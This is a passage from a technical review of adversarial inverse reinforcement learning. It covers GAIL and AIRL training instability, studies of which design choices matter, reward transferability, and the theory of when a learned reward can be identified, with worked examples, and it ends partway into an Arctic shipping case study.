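This shortcut is riskier for AIRL because its discriminator formula contains the current policy's probability. Suppose the expert goes left 80 per cent of the time and the current policy already matches it, but the stored samples contain left and right equally often. If state frequencies are equal, the discriminator's best log-odds are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for left and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for right. The policy therefore still gets a reward for going left more often and can overshoot. AIRL's f equals the log-odds plus log π, which gives 0.25 for left and −2.53 for right, a gap of 2.77 instead of the correct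 1.39. The error fades only as newer samples replace the old ones. The 20-iteration window that Fu and colleagues used limits this error but does not remove it.

### Damping the oscillation

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) described GAIL's training with differential equations for the policy and discriminator. Such a system can settle only where all the rates of change are zero. They proved that if GAIL includes an entropy bonus, the rates are not all zero at the intended end point, where the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator's output D is 1/2 everywhere. The discriminator's reward is constant there, so only the bonus still affects the policy, and it makes the policy more random than the expert's.

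This argument does not apply to AIRL in its ideal form, where f equals log π_E and the policy that maximises f plus entropy is the expert's. Any further entropy bonus would reintroduce the drift.

To remove the drift, Luo and colleagues added correction terms, called controllers, to both equations. They prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to the intended end point, but only in a simplified setting that covers a single time step. The policy's controller also requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the method is trying to learn. The practical version therefore corrects only the discriminator, by subtracting

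(k/2)(D − 1/2)²

from its objective. This pulls D towards 1/2, much as the extra term pulled one player towards zero in the xy game. It has no convergence guarantee, even for a single step.

Damping nonetheless worked well in experiments. When Luo and colleagues added it to a version of GAIL that included Kostrikov and colleagues' changes, training converged five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. On Ant, damping reduced the oscillations about tenfold. The next table compares ordinary GAIL, damped GAIL and AIRL by mean return and standard deviation.

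| Task | Random | Expert | AIRL | GAIL | Damped GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −349 | 2,408 | −121 ± 28 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| HalfCheetah | −293 | 3,465 | 1,837 ± 218 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | −53 | 2,631 | 2,536 ± 142 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 3 | 298 | 269 ± 8 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker | −18 | 2,631 | 1,329 ± 134 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |

AIRL barely improved on a random policy on Ant and closed only about half of the gap to the expert on HalfCheetah and Walker. Fu and colleagues had reported that AIRL performed about as well as GAIL, so these much worse results suggest that AIRL depends heavily on its implementation and settings. The comparison does not include a damped AIRL, in which the same penalty would pull f towards the logarithm of the current policy's probabilities. This does no harm once the policy matches the expert, but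 it could distort the reward before then.

The analysis treats training as continuous, although real updates come in discrete steps. In the xy game, discrete steps turn the circle into an outward spiral. Luo and colleagues review earlier proofs that GAIL converges to some stationary point, which need not be the expert's policy. Proofs of convergence to the expert's policy relied on strong assumptions, such as independent samples and linear dynamics.

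### Half a million agents

Researchers usually tested each remedy with their own settings, which made it hard to tell what mattered. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. The demonstrations came from trained policies in eight tasks and from people in the other two, which were opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. The researchers drew the settings at random and compared options by their 95th-percentile scores, roughly the best score someone could expect after trying 13 random configurations.

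Regularising the discriminator mattered less than earlier studies had suggested. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, agents did very well without it. On harder tasks, spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer responds to its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning, did nearly as well and matched the gradient penalty. Without regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Slow learning seems to stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy.

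The absorbing state was crucial in tasks where episode lengths varied. Rescaling the observations often changed scores more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm did, raising them on some tasks and lowering them on others.

In experiments by Orsini and colleagues, AIRL's log-odds reward was the best choice for demonstrations from trained policies when absorbing states were used. But including log π in the discriminator's formula significantly hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old samples. A likely reason is that the stored samples don't match the current policy. AIRL's shaping term made little difference. They note that AIRL includes log π and the shaping term to make its reward transferable, but their experiments did not test transfer.

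With human demonstrations, the ranking changed and GAIL's reward worked better than AIRL's. The discriminator also needed more regularisation and did better without the actions as input. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the rewards performed differently because they minimise different divergences. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is never more than log 2 in the form they use. AIRL's minimises KL(policy ‖ expert), which becomes infinite if the learner visits a single state that the expert never visits. An exact match was probably impossible in these tasks, because the people could stop when they liked while the agents had to act for exactly 200 steps. Two tasks are a narrow basis for a general rule, but most tests of AIRL and its meta-learned variants use scripted or trained experts, so their results may not carry over to human demonstrations.

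### Blaming the training algorithm for poor transfer

Old samples help an agent learn a policy quickly, but they may worsen the learned reward. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that AIRL's poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. Using a rank condition on the environment's transitions, they argue that large environments seldom prevent AIRL from recovering a state-only reward. They then examine the variance of training.

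An algorithm that learns from samples of an older policy π_b can use importance sampling, which weights each sample by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). The variance of this ratio grows as the policies move apart. If π goes left 80 per cent of the time and π_b goes left 50 per cent, the ratio is 1.6 for going left and 0.4 otherwise, and its variance is 0.36. With samples from π itself, the ratio is always 1. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that the extra variance destabilises the policy's updates and so makes the learned reward worse.

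They therefore propose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from recent samples, to train AIRL in the source environment. SAC then trains the new policy in the target environment, where the reward is fixed and reusing old samples saves time. They test all four pairings of PPO and SAC on five transfers. Three move a reward between mazes with different walls, one disables two of the ant's legs, and one doubles the length of its legs.

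The results are learning curves over five runs. PPO followed by SAC came close to SAC trained on the true reward in all five transfers. Both pairings that used SAC inside AIRL did poorly. PPO in both stages also beat the other methods in the simplest maze transfer but fell behind PPO followed by SAC elsewhere. Testing all four pairings was a good design because it helps distinguish a bad reward from a weak learner in the target environment.

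The experiments support the recommendation better than the explanation. SAC in its usual form does not use the ratio π/π_b, so the variance calculation does not describe the algorithm that failed. Old samples also cause an error in f, which would lead to the same failure. The printed algorithm transfers the discriminator's full log-odds, but the theory concerns only the state-only part, so it is somewhat unclear which reward the experiments used. A weak learner in the target environment also cannot fully explain AIRL's earlier shortfall on the disabled ant, because Fu and colleagues used TRPO, which learns from fresh samples, for both the true and the learned reward.

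### Pretraining the reward as well as the policy

Starting from a cloned policy seems an obvious way to shorten the unstable early phase. Orsini and colleagues found that it helped very little, because the policy deteriorated as soon as it began to learn from an untrained discriminator. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain this with a bound on the gap between the expert's return and the learner's. After K rounds of training, the bound includes the term

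(1/K) · [(expert's lead under the true reward) − (expert's lead under the initial reward)],

where the lead is the expert's expected return minus that of the initial policy. Cloning reduces other parts of the bound but leaves a random initial reward, so this term can stay large.

Their method, CoPT-AIL, also initialises the reward, as r(s,a) = log π_BC(a|s), where π_BC is the cloned policy. For a soft-optimal expert, log π_E(a|s) is the true reward plus a shaping term. Shaping changes the returns of two policies by the same amount if they start from the same states, so it does not affect the expert's lead. One round of cloning therefore provides both starting points. With N demonstrations of H steps, |S| states and |A| actions, the bound on the gap is, apart from constants and logarithms,

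C|S||A|H²/(KN) + √(|S||A|H²/N) + √(|S||A|H⁴/(KN)).

The middle term does not contain K, so more training cannot make up for too few demonstrations. C is the largest ratio between how often the cloned policy and the expert visit a state. It can be very large if the cloned policy drifts into states the expert rarely reaches. The theorem covers problems small enough to store in tables. It applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, so it does not guarantee that the last policy is good.

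In tests on eight simulated control tasks with three runs each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the other methods. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. The guarantee covers imitation but not the reward's use elsewhere. The initial reward, log π_BC, estimates the entangled advantage, which makes a new agent repeat the expert's old choices after the environment changes.

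A learned reward can also mislead a policy that strays far from the demonstrations. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, add a second signal to steady the policy. They train a generative model as the discriminator and use AIRL's log-odds as the reward. The same model also generates an expert-like action in every state the policy visits, and they penalise the policy for departing from it. In their experiments, the two signals together worked better than either alone. The drawback for inverse reinforcement learning is that the reward no longer has to explain the behaviour by itself.

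### Learning without a contest

Other researchers remove the discriminator. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) returns to the feature totals of Abbeel and Ng. It uses successor features, which are the expected discounted feature totals that follow a given state and action. The method adjusts the policy directly to match the expert's successor features, without an adversarial game. It assumes that the expert's reward is a combination of the features. This cannot generally be guaranteed without prior knowledge, so the method learns the features during training. It learns no explicit reward that could be frozen and reused.

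Loop-free inverse reinforcement learning (LFIRL) does recover a reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, replace the contest with a sequence of separate fitting problems. They first train a diffusion policy, which produces expert-like actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. In the process it learns how the log-probability of an action changes as the action changes. For a soft-optimal expert at unit temperature,

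∇_a log π_E(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a),

because the state's value V(s) does not depend on the action. LFIRL fits a Q-function to these gradients, estimates V from Q, and computes the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s'). Each stage runs once and uses the fixed output of the previous one.

The gradients do not determine the offset b(s) in each state. Adding b(s) to both Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s'), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −b. The shaping ambiguity therefore remains even without adversarial training. LFIRL resolves it by choosing the offset that keeps the implied rewards small and the value of absorbing states near zero, but the expert's true reward may not have these properties.

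Across six tasks, LFIRL's rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.66 for AIRL's. LFIRL trained in 1.87 hours on a simulated kitchen task and 0.43 hours in a small maze, compared with 9.55 and 1.38 hours for AIRL, but AIRL's times include training a policy, which LFIRL's user still has to do separately. LFIRL became less accurate with fewer demonstrations because it needs expert actions throughout the relevant states. Chen, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policies in the original environments, so the correlations do not establish whether the rewards would still work if the dynamics changed.

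### Instability inside a meta-learning loop

Meta-learning methods such as Meta-AIRL run adversarial training as an inner loop and use its results to update the shared starting weights. If the inner loop circles a solution, its result depends on when it stops. For example, in the xy game, Reptile with a meta-rate of 0.5 moves the starting point halfway to the inner loop's result. After 31 inner steps, the players are almost opposite their starting point, so this move cuts the starting point's distance from the solution to 9 per cent of its original value. After 63 steps, they have gone all the way round and ended further out, so the same move increases the distance by 18 per cent.

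Averaging can therefore damp or amplify the oscillation. Real tasks also differ in speed and noise, so some inner loops may stop at a good moment and others at a bad one, and the outer update averages them all. Meta-AIRL's separate update rates for the discriminator and policy offer some control over this. MAML's outer gradient also passes through the inner steps, so if those steps magnify small differences in the starting weights, they magnify the gradient too.

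PEMIRL has no inner loop, but its inference network changes the context attached to each demonstration while the reward and policy are still learning. A direct test of how much instability meta-learning adds would train the same method on one task and on many, with and without a stabiliser such as a gradient penalty, and compare the spread in results between runs. No such experiment appears to have been published. The nearest evidence is Gleave and Habryka's mountain-car experiment, where the inner loop itself failed.

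## When the reward can be identified, theory from 2018 to 2026

Even if training converges to the correct solution on unlimited expert data, the resulting probabilities of every action in every state may not determine a unique reward, even up to harmless changes. In that case, a better training method cannot recover the missing information.

### What one expert's policy determines

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy π. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function:

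r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

The formula is a rearrangement of the soft Bellman equation. An observer who knew the expert's values could compute the reward from it, but v can be any function, so behaviour alone contains no information about the values. Any two choices of v give rewards that differ by a potential-based shaping term. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

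Counting gives the same answer. With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 100 numbers of the reward undetermined, one per state.

The action whose reward economists fix in advance to remove this freedom is called the anchor action. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, for example, the anchor is replacing the engine. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, the values must satisfy

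V(s) = γE[V(s') | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

V is the only unobserved term in the equation, which has only one bounded solution. The rewards of all the other actions follow from that solution. However, a wrong anchor reward fits the data as well as the right one. Using a wrong anchor reward amounts to choosing a different potential, so the error appears only when the dynamics change.

### Four conditions for AIRL

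AIRL restricts the form of the reward instead of using the anchor. According to Kang, this works when the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, shared predecessors link all the states, and training reaches the exact saddle point.

At the saddle point, AIRL's function f equals the expert's soft advantage. With a state-only reward r and a single next state s' for each action, this means

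g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Let δ = g − r be the error in the learned reward and Δ = h − V the error in the learned potential. Subtracting one side from the other leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every action available in s. Only the last term can change with the action. As in Fu and colleagues' proof, links between all the states then force Δ to be a constant c everywhere. The equation gives δ = (1 − γ)c, so the learned reward is correct up to a constant.

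The argument also requires every state to be reachable in one step from some state, possibly itself. For example, a garage that a car leaves on its first step and cannot re-enter fails this condition. The potential h at the garage never appears as h(s'), so it is undetermined, and the learned reward there can take any value. This matters only if a new environment lets the car return.

If the learned reward can take the action as an input, the whole shaping ambiguity comes back. A different problem arises if the expert's true reward depends on the action but the learned reward cannot take it as an input. Suppose two buttons open the same door and one is stiff, so the expert mostly presses the easy one. Both presses lead from the same state to the same next state, so f gives them the same value, and no choice of g and h can make f equal the expert's advantage.

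Random outcomes cause two separate difficulties. The advantage doesn't depend on which next state happens to occur, but f does, so the two may not be equal for every transition. Even if they agree on average, the condition on the errors becomes

δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s') | s, a] for every action a.

This requires only that all actions lead to the same average Δ. Take three states, X, Y and Z. From each, a safe action leads to Y and a risky one leads to X or Z with equal probability. If Δ is 0 at X, 1 at Y and 2 at Z, both actions lead to an average Δ of 1. With γ = 0.9, the learned reward can then be wrong by −0.9 at X, 0.1 at Y and 1.1 at Z without affecting behaviour. The linking condition holds because all three states share predecessors, but it does not rule out this error. If a new environment lets the agent stay in Z, the agent receives 1.1 too much reward at every step.

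Kang assesses a repair for random dynamics proposed by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), who learn a model of the environment and replace h(s') with the model's estimate of its average over next states. This lets f match the advantage, apart from errors in the model. The second difficulty remains, because the errors at X, Y and Z leave those averages consistent with the expert's behaviour. The missing property, which Kang calls completeness, is that only constant potentials have the same average next value under every action.

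The exact saddle point is the hardest requirement to check. A discriminator may output 1/2 everywhere because the policy matches the expert perfectly, or because the discriminator is too weak to detect the remaining differences. The theorem needs only that states be linked, but small errors in f can accumulate along a long chain of links. The learner infers the difference in h between two linked states from the difference in f between two actions, divided by γ. If each difference in f is wrong by 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the relative potentials of two states separated by 50 links can be wrong by as much as 5.6.

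### Four rooms

A building with four rooms is a smaller equivalent of the chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the agent's square, and it is easier to calculate with. Rooms A1 and A2 are on one side, and B1 and B2 are on the other. At each step, the agent moves to a room of its choice on the opposite side. As with the chessboard's two colours, the rooms on each side are linked to each other but not to those on the other side.

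With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in both A rooms and subtracting 0.9 in both B rooms does not change the agent's behaviour. The discounted changes sum to 1 starting from side A and to 0 starting from side B, whichever rooms the agent chooses. Any other pair of numbers would also leave its behaviour unchanged, because the agent cannot choose when it will be on each side. An observer can therefore infer from its choices which room it prefers on each side, but not which side it prefers.

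Suppose the true reward is 0 on side A and 0.5 on side B. After the changes, the learned reward is 1 on side A and −0.4 on side B. Both rewards fit the expert's behavior perfectly as long as every move crosses the building.

If the agent gains the option of staying put, the two rewards lead to opposite behavior. Without the entropy bonus, an agent that starts in A1 and maximizes the learned reward stays there and earns a true return of 0. The best policy moves to side B and stays, for a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Even an agent that kept crossing would earn about 2.4. Optimizing the learned reward is therefore worse here than keeping the old policy, although the learned reward fit the demonstrations exactly.

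### A rank condition that misses the ambiguity

Linked states are hard to verify in a large environment, so Zhang, Zhou and Zhou proposed an algebraic condition to replace them. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert chooses the actions, and let I be the identity matrix. They state that AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if

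rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent rows.

The rooms meet this condition, yet the reward remains ambiguous. An expert with no preference between rooms on the same side goes to each opposite room half the time. The rank of P − I is |S| minus the number of independent vectors that P leaves unchanged. For P to leave a vector unchanged, its value in each room must equal the average of its values in the two opposite rooms. Only constant vectors satisfy this, so the rank is |S| − 1 = 3, as required.

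The fault is in the proof. It writes the error in the learned reward as a vector b and derives

(γP − I)f = b,

where f(s) is here the difference between the true and learned Q-values in state s. The proof then examines the solutions of (γP − I)f = 0 as γ approaches 1 and finds that they approach constants. But setting b to zero assumes that the learned reward has no error, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. In the rooms, b is 1 on side A and −0.9 on side B, and the equation holds with f equal to −1 on side A and 0 on side B.

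For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so every error b has a matching f. The proof lost the restriction on b one step earlier, when it averaged the equation over the expert's actions. Before averaging, the equation had to hold for each action separately, which restricts the possible errors.

The condition can also fail when the reward is identifiable. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three states. The agent never leaves the first or the third, and from the second it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. The rank of P − I is 1 instead of 2, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But if the second state has three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, the expert's choices there reveal the relative values of all three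 states, and a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) uses a result from Cao and colleagues to give a correct test, which keeps the actions separate. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the transition matrices of the individual actions, the test stacks the differences T₁ − T₂, T₁ − T₃ and so on into one tall matrix. One expert identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank |S| − 1. In a finite environment, this condition is Kang's completeness property. The matrix for the rooms has rank 2 but needs rank 3, and the matrix for the example with X, Y and Z has rank 1 but needs rank 2. The matrix for the three-state example with separate actions has the required rank of 2.

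Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also argue that their condition nearly always holds in large environments. Since P is usually unknown, they draw each of its rows at random from a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which every set of probabilities that sum to one is equally likely. When the number of states is large, P − I has one singular value of zero, and the others lie within about |S|^(−1/4) of 1. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave consistent results.

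This result concerns the wrong matrix, but its conclusion may well hold for random environments. If each action has its own independently drawn transition matrix, the correct test also succeeds with probability one. That may be why Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in their randomly generated problems.

Real environments rarely have transitions like those drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which let the agent jump from any state to any other in one step. In a maze, the agent can reach only adjacent positions. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend their theorem to environments with obstacles, but only if the obstacles affect a small share of the states. In their maze simulation, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barrier grew wider. The rank argument therefore does not rule out the environment as a cause of AIRL's poor transfer.

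### Several experts with the same reward

A second expert can help identify the reward if it has the same reward as the first but faces a different problem. Suppose an expert can take a payment u now or wait one step for a payment w. There is no penalty for waiting, and nothing follows either payment. The log-odds of taking u are u − γw, where γ is the expert's discount factor. If an expert with γ = 0.9 takes u 31 per cent of the time, the log-odds are −0.8, which fits u = 1 and w = 2 but also u = 0.1 and w = 1. If a less patient expert with γ = 0.5 takes u half the time, then u = 0.5w. Only u = 1 and w = 2 fit both experts.

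Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a reward can be identified up to a constant from two experts who share it, if their discount factors or dynamics differ enough to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Computing the reward from either expert's policy and value function must give the same result, which yields one equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the two experts' values at each state, 2|S| in total, so with two or more actions there are at least as many equations as unknowns.

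Rolland and colleagues turn this into a rank test. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the two experts' transition matrices for that action, and then stack the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. Unlike the conditions for AIRL, this test allows random dynamics and rewards that depend on the action. All 100 random environments they tested, each with 18 states and five actions, had the required rank of 35. A 100-square grid also passed, both when the experts' moves had different levels of randomness and when the experts had different discount factors.

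The test needs accurate transition matrices, because small errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues show that if each estimated matrix is within ε of the true one, the reward can still be identified if the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025. Cao and colleagues note that a very small singular value would also make the recovered reward highly sensitive to errors in the estimated policies.

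In the rooms example, adding a second expert with a different discount factor doesn't help, because that expert still cannot choose its side of the building. Rolland and colleagues prove a broader negative result about exogenous variables, which are parts of the state that evolve independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. If the state contains such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward, even if the variable evolves differently for each expert. The side of the building is an exogenous variable, and so is the weather. A sailor may love or hate windy days, but that preference never influences a decision because the sailor cannot affect the wind.

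By the same reasoning, the missing information is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed experts works in a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In the rooms example, this condition holds as long as the agent must keep crossing and fails once it can stay.

The researchers tested the idea on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never fully identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information. A reward learned from those four gave the optimal policy under a new pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with random productivity, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment),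 the same data determined it exactly.

A single expert can be enough to identify the reward if it acts under a deadline. On its last step, the expert considers only the immediate reward and any known final reward, while its earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this change in behaviour identifies a reward that stays the same over time. One is that the agent can reach every state from the start in the same number of steps. The rooms fail this condition too, because after an even number of moves the agent is always on the side where it began. AIRL could use this information only if the state included the time remaining, since its policy otherwise treats early and late steps alike.

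### Several tasks with different rewards

Meta-learned IRL usually keeps the dynamics fixed and varies the reward, which is the opposite of what these theorems require. Each task then has its own unknown value function, so ten unrelated tasks with 100 states each leave 1,000 free parameters instead of 100.

PEMIRL's reward g(s,m) and potential h(s,m) both depend on the context m, so Kang's proof applies to each context separately. If all four conditions hold, g(s,m) equals the reward for that context's task plus a constant that may differ between contexts. So if a goal has a learned reward of 5 in one context and 3 in another, the expert in the first context does not necessarily value it more. If the states are not all linked, each context can also have its own shaping, such as a different bonus for side A.

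The inference network also cannot reliably assign different contexts to two experts whose rewards differ only by shaping, because they produce the same demonstrations. Suppose one expert in the rooms prefers side A and another prefers side B. PEMIRL has to treat them as the same task, so once staying put becomes possible, its reward is wrong for at least one of them. Adding even thousands of training tasks in the same building does not help, but adding a few in which experts can stay put might, if the training tasks also show how preferences between sides relate to behaviour that is visible in the original building.

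Using several tasks can narrow down the possible rewards when the tasks share part of the reward. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, assumed that each task's reward was the sum of a known part, such as a reward for closing a drawer, and an unknown part that described how the robot should behave in any task. They used AIRL to learn the unknown part, with the same function f in every task's discriminator. The experts were simulated robot arms that also had to keep either hand speed or action size near a target value.

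When given demonstrations of a single task, the arm learned the desired behaviour during AIRL training. A new arm trained on the frozen reward did not, even with the same task and target position. In the speed experiment, the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. Shaping could explain a low correlation but not the new arm's failure, because it leaves behaviour unchanged in the original environment. The failure suggests that training had not reached the saddle point. One possible cause is that Glazer and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic, which reuses old samples.

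They next trained on five target positions within one task. The table gives the new arm's speed or action size as a fraction of the desired value, so 1 is ideal. The ranges cover five tasks, each used in turn for training.

| Where the learned reward was used | Speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, new target positions | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
| A different task | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |

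The learned reward transferred to new positions but not to new tasks. In a later test on an unseen task, an arm trained only on the known task reward reached about 0.40 of the desired speed and 0.52 of the desired action size. Results were similar across tasks, so the learned reward contributed little there.

Training on six different tasks, with five positions each, gave much better results. On an unseen task, the new arm's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 without the learned reward. For action size, the figures were 2.75, 2.95 and 1.57. The learned reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size, and the arms still completed the task in about 99 per cent or more of attempts.

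The saddle-point equation suggests why variety helped. At the optimum for one task, f equals the shared reward plus γE[V(s')] − V(s), where V is the expert's value function for that task. With a single task, f can absorb this value term completely, but it cannot do so across many tasks because their value functions differ and f is the same for all of them. Training on many tasks therefore favours what they have in common. The five positions within one task presumably had similar value functions, which would explain why that reward worked only nearby. However, the experiment gave the learner the task-specific rewards, which PEMIRL and Meta-AIRL have to infer. When Glazer and colleagues used multi-task AIRL to learn the entire reward, the arm succeeded only 64 to 68 per cent of the time and was further from the desired behaviour than an arm with no learned reward.

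### Experts who are not noisily optimal

The theorems about soft-optimal experts assume that the expert's discount factor and the weight it places on entropy are known. An error in the entropy weight matters little. If the true weight is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, the inferred reward is twice the true one, and a new agent with a weight of 1 behaves just as the expert would.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will misread the expert's preferences. In the payment example, the impatient expert with γ = 0.5 is indifferent between 1 now and 2 later. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and knows that the immediate payment is worth 1 will infer that the later one is worth 1.11. This fits the expert's behavior perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from the data. The expert's systematic mistakes are just as hard to detect. A driver who misses a hidden turning half the time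 looks the same as one who doesn't mind which road to take.

The learner may also be wrong about the expert's dynamics, for example because the expert drove a car with better brakes. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, compare a maximum causal entropy learner that gets demonstrations from the wrong environment with one that gets them from its own. The difference in true return is at most

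γR_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, added up over next states. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the environments differ by moving one per cent of the probability from one next state to another. Then d is 0.02 and the bound is 1.8, when no return can exceed 10. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so in the worst case a small mismatch really can cost this much. Their remedy is to train a policy against the least favourable dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own, which performed more steadily than the standard method in their experiments.

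Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the expert's mistakes. They ask for an upper limit ε_k on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible performance. If d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy, they keep every reward r for which

max over d of Σ r(s,a)d(s,a) − Σ r(s,a)d_k(s,a) ≤ ε_k.

The feasible reward set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator's suboptimality is within its declared limit. These constraints are linear, so linear programming can search the set in a small environment. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the limits are correct, the true reward is in the set, but a single demonstrator who is worse than declared can exclude it.

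Demonstrators can be informative together even when none is nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that teleported the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best score under the learned reward, so zero would mean that this policy was also optimal under the learned reward. With their method, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With maximum entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours whatever the demonstrators do most often, and any given portal went unused by most of them. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum entropy IRL, or learning from a ranking of the demonstrators, keeps a fixed error while the guaranteed bound on their own method's error becomes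 as small as desired.

They then applied the method to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The correct answer scored higher than one with at most one error 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy IRL.

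The method's weak point is that the limits ε_k are rarely known in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, but the guarantees apply only if the limits are valid. Even a perfect result leaves the older ambiguity in place, because the method aims to recover the set of all rewards that make the optimal policy optimal in one fixed environment, including shaped rewards and constant rewards. To choose among them, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. This excludes constant rewards, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward will still be right after the dynamics change.

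## Controlled tests of context and shared discriminators, 2026

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on tasks they had designed to differ. In recorded human behaviour, nobody knows in advance whether people who act differently want different things. One captain may keep further from the ice than another because they tolerate less risk, or because there was more ice that month. A context variable can capture a difference in risk tolerance, but if only the ice differed, a single reward that takes the ice as an input can explain both voyages.

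### Three models of Arctic shipping

Vaishnav Vaidheeswaran and colleagues examined this problem in *Does Latent Context Help?*, using position signals from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic from July to October of each year between 2016 and 2024. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 6.9 kilometres wide, so a voyage became a series of moves between neighbouring cells. Each model received 20 inputs: five measurements of wind, waves and ice, six numbers for the ship's position and the distance and direction to its destination, and nine fixed properties of the ship.

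The simplest model was maximum causal entropy IRL, with one linear reward for all ships. A second model, which the researchers call AIRL, replaced the linear reward with a neural network, also shared by all ships. PEMIRL added an eight-dimensional context variable for each ship, inferred from three of its other voyages. AIRL and PEMIRL had the same reward architecture, optimiser and training budget, so a difference between them should come from the context rather than from a more flexible reward.

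The study uses the name AIRL for a variant of Fu and colleagues' method. The variant's discriminator is an ordinary classifier whose formula omits the policy's action probabilities, and the classifier's raw score, the log-odds, is used directly as the reward. This makes the variant closer to GAIL than to the original AIRL, which the researchers tested separately.

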